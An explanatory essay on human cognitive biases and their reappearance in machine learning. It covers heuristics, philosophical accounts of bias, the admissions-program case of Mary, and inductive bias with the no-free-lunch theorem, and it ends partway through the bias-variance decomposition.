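# Human cognitive biases in machine learning: how they are reproduced, and whether to aim at less bias or at objectivity

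## Human shortcuts, learning machines and three possible aims

A cognitive bias is a systematic pattern in judgement. Psychologists usually identify it by its departure from a stated norm, a standard for what counts as correct, rational or fair, such as the laws of probability. They first studied these biases in people, and researchers now also look for them in machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People wrote, labelled or decided many of those examples. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from human text, and *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) connects this with the human-like biases in their output. This raises a factual question about which human biases reappear in machines and by what route, and a design question about whether developers should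 try to reduce particular biases or aim for something more ambitious, such as objectivity.

### Heuristics and the errors they lead to

People rarely have the time or information to work out a probability properly, so they rely on heuristics, shortcuts in judgement that use part of the available information and work well in some settings. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic account in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which describes three heuristics and the errors that follow from each.

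Representativeness means judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. Suppose a neighbour describes Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail. Asked whether Steve is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer, most people lean towards librarian, because the description fits. But there are many more farmers than librarians, so shy, tidy farmers may well outnumber shy, tidy librarians. People who judge by resemblance alone neglect the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a group before one knows anything about the individual.

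Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because people recall common things more easily. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall, as when a driver passes an overturned car and for a while thinks accidents are more likely.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to whatever number came first. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, someone who has just read that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstate roads last year may guess that the state has a few hundred thousand inhabitants, when it has over 20 million. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, so that the first number carried no information, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at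 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described framing effects in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. A patient who prefers a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% death rate has been misled by the wording, since the second surgeon succeeds 89% of the time. In the best-known experiment, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected result. The certain programme was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22% when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

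These effects have lasted. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put the old problems to 2,058 US adults and reproduced nearly all the published results, framing and anchoring included. Participants who first considered whether there were more or fewer than 65 African countries in the UN guessed 48 on average, and those who considered 12 guessed 26. The true number is 54, so the people with the high anchor came closer to it. A single answer therefore cannot reveal this kind of bias. It shows up in the difference between groups, which ought not to exist if the first number is irrelevant. (Without a wheel of fortune, some participants may reasonably have taken the number in the question as a hint, so part of the gap may not be an error at all.)

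Researchers in a rival tradition study how well shortcuts work in conditions that suit them. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, treat how well heuristics work in an uncertain world as an empirical question. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a fielder who catches a high ball by fixing their gaze on it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The fielder ignores wind, spin and distance and still arrives where the ball comes down.

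They also report tests on prediction problems, such as guessing which of two schools has more dropouts. One heuristic checks the clues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that separates the two options. Averaged over 20 studies, it looked up 2.4 clues and predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighed all 7.7 available clues. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that experiments in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman almost always set out to catch people breaking a rule. The complaint is partly justified, because such experiments show that a shortcut can fail and how, but are a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary life.

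### How a norm exposes a bias

Arithmetic can sometimes show whether an answer departs from a norm. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a medical test for it comes back positive for 90% of those who have it (the hit rate) and 10% of those who do not (the false-positive rate). How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the condition?

Many people answer something near 90%. The norm is Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

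(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.33%

Counting people makes it easier to see why. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the condition, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who do not have it, 99 test positive. Only 9 of the 108 people who test positive therefore have the condition. People who answer 90% confuse the chance that someone with the condition tests positive with the chance that someone who tests positive has the condition, and they leave out the base rate.

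Experts make the same mistake. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, put an almost identical problem about breast cancer screening to 160 gynaecologists. The right answer was about 9%, but 60% of them said 80% to 90%, and another 19% said 1%. After a training session that taught them to count people as above, 87% could do the calculation. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) compares two older studies of a similar medical problem. In one, 18% of participants were right; in the other, which stated the problem in frequencies, 56% were. The paper also points out that people can make the same mistake when judging a program that tells cats from dogs. To know how far to trust the answer "cat", one needs to know what share of the animals are cats, as well as the program's accuracy on each animal.

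People neglect base rates more completely in some problems than in others. Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a personality sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They then asked how likely it was that the sketch described an engineer. Whatever is in the sketch, Bayes' rule requires the odds to be (70/30)², or 5.44, times higher with the first pool than with the second. The two groups gave practically the same answers. In the 2025 replication, the average answers were 68% for the first pool and 52% for the second. Toubia and colleagues count this as the one between-group result that failed to replicate. Their participants did use the base rate, but much too little, since the two averages, roughly converted to odds, differ by a factor of about two instead of 5.44.

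Probability judgements can obey the laws of probability and still fail another norm. Tversky and Kahneman observe that if a gambler believes tails becomes more likely after each run of heads, his probabilities could be perfectly consistent with one another. They would still conflict with his belief that earlier tosses do not affect later ones. Someone therefore has to decide which norm applies.

### Implicit and context-dependent

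An implicit bias is one that nobody has stated and that the person who has it often does not notice. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives an example from vision in *Varieties of Bias* (2024). When people look at a flat picture of shaded circles, some circles seem to bulge outwards and others to sink in, because the visual system treats light as coming from above. Vision scientists found this assumption by experiment, and hardly anyone discovers it by introspection.

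Biases of judgement are similarly hard to notice. People whose predictions come true only half the time when they feel 90% certain would have to group their predictions by confidence and keep a tally to find this out. Tversky and Kahneman note that people don't naturally do this.

A context-dependent bias comes from a shortcut that helps in one setting and misleads in another. People judge distance partly by sharpness, since distant things look blurred, so they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days. Similarly, the assumption that light comes from above helps people under the sun but would mislead a deep-sea creature if most of its light came from below.

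### How a classifier and a language model learn

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Its developers collect past cases and label each one with the answer they want the program to give. The program computes its answer from the features of the case and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the program's answers with the labels and makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the error. The developers then test the program on cases they held back from training.

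Nothing in this procedure checks the labels. Johnson imagines a program that screens applicants for graduate study in mathematics, trained on records of which admitted students went on to successful careers. The records contain no outcomes for the applicants whom earlier committees rejected.

A language model learns by the same kind of adjustment, in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next piece more probable. No one needs to write labels, because the correct answer is already in the text. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict, including grammar and facts but also the stereotypes and reasoning errors that leave traces in what people write.

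Post-training then turns this text predictor into something more useful. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, or they ask people to compare answers and reward the kind the raters prefer. They also reward answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. Human raters have their own biases, so post-training can add a bias as well as weaken one.

After training, the model continues a user's prompt, normally with its parameters fixed. The wording of the prompt, or an irrelevant number in it, can still change the answer. So a bias in the output may depend on what the model learned, how the user worded the question, or both.

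### Four things people mean by "bias"

Much of the disagreement about biased machines comes from a word with several meanings. Johnson's admissions program can illustrate four of them.

A judgement bias is a cognitive bias about quantities, probabilities or choices. For example, an admissions officer who rates an application higher after glancing at a high number on an unrelated form is showing anchoring, regardless of who the applicant is. A social bias is a systematic tendency to treat or describe people differently by group membership. If the program gives women lower scores than men with the same record, it has a social bias, even if it makes no arithmetic errors. Knipper and colleagues observe that research on language models has paid more attention to social biases than to cognitive ones. Both kinds can affect the same judgement, because a stereotype supplies the picture of a typical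 member that representativeness relies on. Even then, different norms apply: accuracy and consistency for the judgement bias, and fairness for the social bias.

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is wrong on average in a particular direction. If past committees picked up signs in interviews of promise that the records leave out, the admitted students were better than they look on paper. A program trained on them will tend to overestimate the prospects of applicants in general. This statistical bias could affect every group equally, and collecting more records of the same kind would not remove it.

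Inductive bias, the fourth meaning, is the set of assumptions that leads a learning system to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. It need not be a fault. This year's applicants are not in the admissions program's training data, so the program can score them only by relying on an assumption, perhaps that people with similar records will have similar careers. The past records alone cannot prove that assumption right. Similarly, the visual system relies on its assumption about light to settle on one scene when the image on the retina fits several.

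### Reducing bias, eliminating it, and being objective

Making a machine less biased, making it unbiased and making it objective are distinct aims, though people who want better machines often speak of them as points on one scale. Progress towards one may bring no progress towards another.

Bias reduction means making named biases smaller. It requires a norm and a way to measure departures from it, and it can succeed partially. In his session with the gynaecologists, for example, Gigerenzer taught a method for avoiding one error and counted how many doctors could then get the answer right. This required no theory of the perfectly unbiased doctor. The aim's weakness is that it is narrow, since the session gave no assurance about anchoring or about how the same doctors treat different groups of patients.

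Bias elimination means removing all bias, and whether that makes sense depends on which of the four meanings of bias is intended. Zero is a sensible target for anchoring on a random number, even if it is hard to reach. It is not a sensible target for inductive bias, because a visual system with no assumptions about light would have no grounds for choosing between a bump and a hollow, and a classifier with no assumptions would have no basis for classifying a new case. Anyone who wants to eliminate bias therefore has to decide which biases are bad, and philosophers' accounts of bias differ on this.

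Objectivity, in the sense of judging independently of any particular standpoint, is a third, separate aim. If two people face the disease that threatens 600, one might always choose the certain rescue of 200 and the other always gamble on saving everyone, however the question is worded. Neither shows a framing effect, and the two programmes have the same expected result, so arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either choice. They still disagree because their attitudes to risk differ, and correcting more errors will not settle that. Similarly, Bayes' rule gives 8.33% in the medical test, but whether that is high enough to justify an unpleasant follow-up procedure depends on how one weighs a missed illness against needless treatment.

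A measurement can also be biased without favouring anyone's point of view. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high gives the same reading whoever looks at it.

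## What makes something a bias

Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, defends a norm-theoretic account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. This account best fits cases like a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, which its owner would be right to correct. Louise Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, defends a functional account, on which a bias is whatever settles a conclusion that the evidence leaves open. Johnson does too, and both start from cases like the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which nobody would want to correct because it usually helps us see depth well.

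Johnson describes both accounts of bias as explications, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for clear concepts that replace messy everyday ones for some theoretical purpose. A single odd example therefore does not refute either account, though enough of them would suggest that the account is no longer about bias.

### Bias as a departure from a norm

The norms in Kelly's account can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe). One plausible norm is to believe what one's evidence supports, so people who regularly believe whatever suits them are biased. Another is to treat people with respect, so someone who regularly fails to respect one group is also biased. The word "genuine" excludes norms that are merely conventional or statistical. Left-handed people, for example, are not biased just because they are in the minority.

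Which norm applies can depend on a person's role. A Public Discourse review of Kelly's book describes a hypothetical woman who deliberates impartially when a child to whom she has a special obligation is in danger. Most people would find her callous, but they would not think this of a lifeguard, whose job is to protect everyone at the pool impartially.

The word "systematic" excludes random error. A more critical review, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses Kelly's example of an incompetent basketball referee. A defender who steps sideways into the path of the player with the ball commits a foul called blocking. The referee sometimes calls this correctly and sometimes penalises the attacker for charging. His mistakes have no pattern, so he is unbiased, but he would be biased if he made them only when they helped his favourite team.

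Some systematic departures from a norm do not seem to be biases. Johnson gives the example of someone who always pronounces "Gödel", the name of a logician, as "girdle". It would be odd to call this speaker biased. Kelly himself discusses mispronunciation, as well as people who always make the same mistake in long division, and replies that an explication may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

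The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Kelly's account has problems beyond borderline cases. Suppose someone regularly reasons, "If it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it has rained." On Kelly's account, this person is biased because they break a rule of logic, but the reviewer thinks they are simply making a mistake. The reviewer thinks the same of an imagined referee who always mistakes blocking for charging, equally often against both teams.

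These two examples are weaker than they look. Psychologists already call base-rate neglect a bias, and it is a regular failure to follow a rule of probability, so a regular failure to follow a rule of logic seems to count too. The referee may also be biased, since his mistake always favours defenders, even if it favours neither team. Mispronunciation and long division are harder to explain away, because it is difficult to say what the errors would favour.

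The opposite difficulty is a bias that departs from no genuine norm, such as the assumption that light comes from above. As Johnson sets it out, Kelly's answer begins with the popular idea that one should treat like cases alike, which Kelly calls the symmetry norm. Buridan's ass, a donkey in an old philosophical puzzle, stands equally far from two identical bales of hay. If it followed this norm, it could not choose between them and would starve. So there is sometimes good reason to treat like cases differently, and the symmetry norm is not always a genuine norm. If the donkey always went left, people might still call it biased, because they would compare it with the symmetry norm. On this view, harmless biases break a norm that people presume but that does not apply.

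### Bias as a way of settling open questions

The donkey's problem is very common, because evidence almost never supports only one conclusion. Antony, following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, notes that infinitely many hypotheses are logically consistent with any finite amount of data, a problem known as underdetermination. Something other than evidence has to narrow the choice, and on the functional account, biases do this. Johnson defines them roughly as non-evidential assumptions that systematically reduce the possible hypotheses to a manageable number. Her slogan is that "bias exists anywhere induction does", where induction means any inference whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee.

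The shading in the picture of circles fits three scenes: a bump beside a hollow, lit from above; a hollow beside a bump, lit from below; and grey ink on a flat page, which is what the picture actually is. The visual system assumes that light comes from above, so it interprets the shading as the first scene. It also assumes that the spots on a patterned surface are roughly equal in size and shape, so a page of unequal ellipses can look like a surface that slants away from the viewer.

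Antony finds the same pattern in learning. The philosopher David Hume argued that people cannot learn from experience that the future will resemble the past, because they must already assume it before past experience can be evidence of anything. The linguist Noam Chomsky observed that children master their language by about the age of four, although the speech they hear fits many grammars. He concluded that some grammatical structure is innate.

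If biases are this useful, the word "bias" cannot be a criticism in itself. Antony illustrates this with a slightly bent coin, which lands more often with its hollow side up. Nothing is wrong with the coin, and stage magicians use such coins to entertain people. But it is wrong to use one to bet against people who think it is fair.

### Four evaluators reject Mary

Johnson tests the functional account on a case in which three evaluators reject Mary, an applicant for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality, but Mary just seems less suitable to her, for reasons she does not put into words and could not defend if questioned. The third evaluator is the admissions program from the previous section.

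All three go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuited to mathematics. *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (Johnson, 2024) uses this pattern to define a social bias as something that responds to underdetermination by taking in a person's social category and producing a trait stereotypical of that category. The steps in between can vary. Mr. T has a belief he is happy to publish, and Ms. O has an automatic association. The program has neither; it only compares Mary with earlier successful students, most of whom were men.

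If bias meant prejudiced belief, only Mr. T would count as biased. That definition would also imply that the way to find a bias is to ask people what they think, which wouldn't work with Ms. O.

Kelly's account can also cover all three evaluators, but it explains them differently. If they disregard Mary's excellent grades, they depart from the norm of following the evidence, and if they reject her because they do not respect women, they break a moral norm. The program is a harder case because it cannot respect or disrespect anyone. Johnson lists specifying which norms apply to it as work still to do. One possible norm is that applicants with equally good records should receive equal scores.

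A fourth evaluator, Dr. R, is a harder case for both accounts. Dr. R looks only at standardised test scores, avoids information about gender, and rejects Mary because her scores are low. This method treats people with the same score the same way. But suppose women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation. Johnson argues that Dr. R's method may then be biased against women, since the same unfair pattern explains both the low scores and the method's tendency to exclude women. The scores have become a proxy for gender, meaning that they stand in for it because the two are correlated.

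Kelly comes close to the same conclusion by a different route. In the abstract of a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that a person can count as biased because of their social environment, even if everything in their own head is working perfectly. On either account, nobody can rule out bias in an evaluator, whether a person or a program, by inspecting only its internal workings.

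### What makes a bad bias bad

Defenders of the functional account hold that biases are neither good nor bad in themselves, so they still have to explain what is wrong with rejecting Mary. Antony answers that a bias is bad when it operates in the wrong environment, which means the same mental habit can be helpful in one place and harmful in another.

Her main example is the habit of assuming that members of a category share a hidden nature. Most adults accept the statement "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. According to the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, they accept it because the disease is dangerous and distinctive of ticks, so they think of every tick as a potential carrier. This is usually harmless with ticks, but the same habit can lead people who see a religious or ethnic group as alien to judge the whole group by the violence of a very few members.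 People do not judge their own groups this way, where they recognise individual differences.

Antony's answer also covers true generalisations. Suppose most women do put family before career. Offering this as the reason elite universities employ few women scientists suggests that women are simply like that, and hides the social conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between the two. A generalisation can therefore accurately describe an unjust society and still mislead people about its causes.

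Accuracy therefore cannot be the only test of a bias. According to Johnson, Antony proposed in earlier work that a bias should be judged by how likely it is to lead to the truth. Johnson calls this a good start but also wants to know how the bias works. For example, one person may assume that men are dangerous because they believe men share a dangerous inner nature, and the assumption is justified only if that belief is true. Another person may make the same assumption based only on frequencies they have picked up, in which case it is justified only while those frequencies hold. Both would react the same way to a man they don't know. But an argument against hidden natures might change the first person's mind and have no effect on the second, who might respond better to repeated examples of harmless men.

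Another doubt is whether reliability is enough. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes Kelly to think that an inborn belief that some animal is dangerous can be knowledge, even without evidence, if evolution made it no accident that the belief is true. The reviewer objects with the example of Truenorth, a man born with a reliable internal compass but no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun around, he points north ten times out of ten. The reviewer denies that he knows he is pointing north, because from his own point of view he might as well be guessing. The example is persuasive for a man at his first test, but less persuasive as an objection to trusting vision, because people have a lifetime of successful reaching and stepping to support their trust in their eyes.

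Antony herself makes an exception to the idea that only the environment is at fault. She argues that a bias towards conclusions one wants to be true lacks the justification that useful biases have. An assumption about light is justified by its success, but wishful thinking has no such check against the world. For this reason she thinks that tobacco companies should not pay for research into the health effects of smoking. It is hard to imagine an environment in which wishful thinking would be a good way to find things out. So at least one kind of bias is bad because of the norm it breaks, and the functional account needs its rival's explanation in this case.

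### The exchange of 2025

In 2025 *Philosophical Studies* published comments by Johnson, Daniel Greco and Selim Berker on Kelly's book, and Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias*. Kelly disagrees with Johnson, arguing that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination.

An example shows the force of this objection. Suppose a referee clearly sees a foul but ignores it because he supports the team that committed it. The evidence settles the matter, and his bias consists in disregarding it. Johnson had already discussed a version of the objection, which she credits to Kelly. People with confirmation bias favour whatever supports their existing beliefs, and people with status quo bias prefer to leave things as they are. Neither bias seems to be a way of choosing between equally good options. Johnson suggests in reply that such biases probably evolved from abilities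 that did solve problems of underdetermination, though she admits that those problems would be difficult to identify.

Whether the functional account covers the referee depends on how strong underdetermination has to be. If it means only that the evidence is logically consistent with several hypotheses, the referee's evidence is underdetermining too, because the player might have slipped or the referee might have misperceived what happened. The account then covers the case but does not explain what the referee did wrong. If underdetermination means that the evidence supports several hypotheses equally well, the account explains the visual system well but does not cover the referee. Kelly's objection is therefore strong against the claim that underdetermination explains every bias, but it does not weaken the claim that learning requires assumptions.

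Kelly says that "bias" has a pejorative sense, as in "a biased judge", and a non-pejorative sense, as in "a biased coin". He relies on the second to deal with apparent counterexamples. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction does not resolve those counterexamples, and that there is reason to doubt whether "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. If Berker is right, the functional account is not about bias in the ordinary sense, and neither are engineers when they speak of a learning system's inductive bias.

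*In Defense of Bias* argues against the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. The word's history supports Kelly. In an extract from the book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly traces the current uses of "bias" to lawn bowls. Players in the 1500s used balls weighted on one side, usually with lead, so that they rolled in a curve. This was called the ball's bias, and it made the game interesting. A word's origin does not settle its current meaning, but statisticians, vision scientists and engineers all use "bias" without implying blame, and it would be strange if they were all misusing it. The practical lesson of Berker's argument is that the two uses are easy to confuse. For example, a proof that every learning system has inductive biases does not excuse a program that gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

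### Kahneman and Gigerenzer on what counts as an error

Psychologists had a similar dispute decades earlier. Johnson compares Kelly's account to the work of Tversky and Kahneman, who identified biases as systematic departures from rationality, and the functional account to that of Gigerenzer, who stresses how useful shortcuts can be in a complex world.

The comparison is helpful but not exact, because Gigerenzer also relies on a norm. The heuristic that stops at the first clue separating two options breaks the rule of weighing all the available evidence, but it predicted new cases better than multiple regression. Whether using it is an error depends on whether one cares more about following the rule or predicting correctly. Stafford points out in *good bias* that logic and probability, the standards behind many of the original studies, seem beyond question at first.

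Bias is more open to dispute in choices than in predictions. Jacob Nebel argued in a 2015 paper (abstract on PhilArchive) against the assumption, held by many economists and philosophers, that status quo bias must be irrational. On one view he discusses, it is rational to have some bias towards valuable things that already exist. If so, someone who refuses to exchange an old family house for a slightly better one may not be making a mistake.

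Still, the two camps agree about some cases. When Gigerenzer taught gynaecologists to count patients, he was teaching them to get the answer that Bayes' rule gives, and neither camp thinks the gynaecologists' original mistake was a shortcut that suited the environment. The norm is in doubt mainly when consistent reasoning isn't the most successful, or when the question is what to value.

### Accusations of bias and the blind spot

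If a bias is a departure from a norm, people who accept different norms will find bias in different places. Suppose Anna thinks that a newspaper covers politics fairly and Ben thinks that it leans to the left. Ben is judging the newspaper by his own idea of balance. By Anna's standard, Ben is biased, because he regularly sees a lean that is not there. Kelly's paper *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people accused of bias so often reply that the accuser is biased. Kelly argues that the way people disagree is sometimes enough to commit a person to thinking that the others are biased, and not merely mistaken.

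This could also explain the bias blind spot, the tendency of people to see themselves as less biased than others. People judge themselves and others by the norms they already accept, and they usually find that their own judgements fit those norms well while other people's depart from them more. Kelly concludes that introspection is bound to be an unreliable way to detect one's own biases, and that no change to human psychology could have made it reliable.

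The review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* attributes the blind spot to differences in how people perceive themselves and others, and to the wish to think well of oneself. The blind spot begins in childhood and appears across cultures, and researchers have found it in medicine, law, investing and human resources. These psychological explanations are compatible with Kelly's, because even a doctor with no vanity would still judge her own decisions by her own standards. But Kelly's argument does not show how large we should expect the blind spot to be or why some people have more of it than others. In reply to Greco, he accepts that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

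People can also notice some of their biases by checking their past decisions. A teacher who accepts that she should mark boys and girls alike can compare the marks she has given and find that she hasn't done so. This works because she has records and already accepts the norm. If her norm itself is skewed, the records will look fine to her, and she will need someone who disagrees with her to notice the bias. But people with stronger blind spots are more likely to ignore advice and respond less well to training against other biases, according to the textbook chapter by Yang, Hitti and colleagues (2025) in *Judgement and Decision Making*.

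Complaints about machines depend on norms in the same way. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that people who call an algorithm biased in a policy debate are often imposing a particular norm on others as well as describing the algorithm. With that norm comes a demand to correct the algorithm, compensate its victims or restrict its use. The paper holds that such demands need a public justification. Critics of the program that rejected Mary would therefore have to state which norm it breaks and defend that norm to people who do not already share it.

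### Whether anyone could eliminate all bias

On Kelly's account, eliminating all bias is a coherent aim. It means making judgements that never depart systematically from a genuine norm. Random mistakes could remain, so a referee who confuses two fouls without any pattern meets the standard, at least for those fouls.

Avoiding all bias may nevertheless be impossible, or unwise. Kelly argues that rationality can sometimes require a person to be biased, even in the pejorative sense, so that they could avoid bias only by being irrational. Misleading evidence might produce such a case. People who once concluded from the evidence they had that the sun goes round the earth followed the norm of believing what the evidence supports, but departed from the norm of believing what is true. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Kelly is wrong to see bias here, because truth is the goal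 of inquiry, while the norm is only to follow the evidence. On the critic's view this case involves no conflict between norms, but if Kelly is right, a person who wanted to be free of all bias would have to choose which norm to break.

On the functional account, eliminating all bias is self-defeating for the same reason that it makes no sense to aim for zero inductive bias. Formal results in computer science support this for learning programs. Antony says that if people managed to base their opinions strictly on the evidence, they would end up knowing less.

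Defenders of the functional account can still aim to remove harmful biases, as long as they have a norm for telling which ones are harmful. Johnson describes two ways to intervene. The first is to change the system itself, for instance by altering its training data. In Mary's case, this would mean correcting the records that the admissions program learns from. Such changes are usually easier but often give only a short-term solution. The second is to change the regularities in the world that the system has learned to track, which is harder but lasts longer. Here, that would mean removing whatever has kept women from succeeding in mathematics.

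## Why a learning system needs assumptions the data do not supply

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program cannot generalize from examples without a bias. By this he meant, in the definition that Gordon and Desjardins quote, anything that leads the program to prefer one general rule to another when both fit the examples. Engineers now call this inductive bias. The argument is short enough to check by hand, but people often conclude more from it than it proves.

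### Four rules for two bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use breakfast as an example. A program has to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three features: whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the program has seen six of them, none of which was tasty. The two it has not seen are both hot and bright, one smelly and one not. Four rules fit everything so far:

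- No bowl is tasty.
- All hot, bright bowls are tasty, and no others.
- Only hot, bright, smelly bowls are tasty.
- Only hot, bright bowls without a smell are tasty.

Each rule is right about all six bowls, but they disagree about the seventh.

The examples a program has seen are logically consistent with either label for a case it has not seen. To generalise, the program must choose one label, and consistency with its examples gives it no basis for choosing. Mitchell therefore concludes that a program that generalises must rely on something else, which is its inductive bias.

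Taking a vote among the rules does not help, because the smelly bowl is tasty under two of them and not under the other two. One more example does not help either, because after seven bowls two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. Most people would choose the rule that no bowl is tasty, since it is simple and continues the pattern. That may well be sensible, but preferring simple rules that continue a pattern is itself an inductive bias.

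A program that had seen all eight kinds of bowl would need no bias, because it would have nothing left to predict. Real problems have too many possible cases for a program to see them all. An image of 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, can take more than 10⁷⁷ forms, for example.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose each of the four rules is equally likely to be true. Whatever the program predicts about the two unseen bowls, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and both wrong under the remaining rule. Its average error rate is one half, which is what it would get by tossing a coin.

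*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave the general result, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. With two labels and every mistake counted equally, that error is one half. This is because, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, every situation in which a classifier does well on new cases has an inverse situation in which it does badly, and the two cancel out.

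One consequence concerns cross-validation, which means testing each prediction method on data held back from training and keeping the one with the lowest error. Averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who kept the method with the highest error would predict just as well.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would work like the colleague. He treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. How well an algorithm performs depends on how well it is aligned with the problems people actually give it. He argues that the preference for cross-validation must also rest on some assumption about those problems, and that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally.

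Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorem proves less than its fame suggests, because the equal weighting amounts to assuming that nobody can learn from experience. It implies that however many bowls one has tasted, the next is still fifty-fifty. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that all learning algorithms are equally good. They keep the weaker claim, which involves no averaging, that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well. This rules out a universal learner, but it gives no reason to think that all algorithms are equally good in the world we live in.

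### General learning rules and local assumptions

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the developer chooses for the problem at hand. A basic procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The same procedure can serve equally well for oatmeal or tumours, so the assumptions specific to either problem lie in the choice of candidates.

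Mathematicians can prove something about the procedure itself. Suppose there are N candidates and n training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. Then the chosen candidate's expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, this comes to about 5.9 percentage points. With a million candidates, it rises only to 8.3. A procedure that picked the candidate with the most mistakes would get similarly close to the worst candidate. So there is good reason to prefer the procedure that picks the one with the fewest mistakes, whatever the candidates are.

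However, the guarantee does not cover how good the best candidate is. If every candidate is poor, the procedure will find a poor one. This is why the guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. When labels are random and the number of possible cases is vast, nearly every candidate is wrong about half the time, so coming close to the best of them is no use.

Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind usually count errors on all cases, including those in the training data, and that they hold the true situation fixed although nobody knows what it is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting only errors outside the training data often gives almost the same result in practice. The remaining disagreement seems smaller than it sounds, since both sides accept that someone has to supply an assumption about the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that, given such an assumption,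 some methods are provably better than others. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that a learning method can be justified relative to a set of candidates, but that no set of candidates has an absolute justification.

People often have good grounds for their local assumptions. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, describes a program from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits from postcodes on US mail. Its designers knew that a detector for some small feature, such as the end of a stroke, is likely to be useful anywhere in an image, and that a digit shifted slightly is still the same digit. They built this knowledge into the program's structure by making it apply the same small detectors across the whole image, a design known as a convolutional network. (Whether such choices also involve moral or political values is a separate question.)

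General rules and local assumptions are harder to separate in today's much larger neural networks. Sterkenburg notes that these networks' inductive bias appears to come partly from their structure and partly from the general procedure that adjusts their parameters. Developers can therefore use an assumption without having chosen it or written it down.

### When a biased estimate is the better one

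Statistical bias, which means being wrong on average in a particular direction, can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose a gardener tests a new fertiliser on four plots to estimate how much it adds to the harvest on average. The gain varies from plot to plot with a standard deviation of 3 kilograms. The obvious estimate is the average of the four results. A gardener who has found that most fertilisers disappoint might halve that average.

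To compare the two, statisticians imagine repeating the experiment many times and split the expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Noise is variation in the outcome that no estimate could predict. Noise is zero here because the gardener wants to know the average gain. If she wanted to predict the gain on one new plot, noise would add 3² = 9 to every figure below.

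The formula comes from splitting each error into two parts, the difference between the estimate and the average estimate and the difference between the average estimate and the truth. Squaring their sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the estimates' differences from their own average cancel out.

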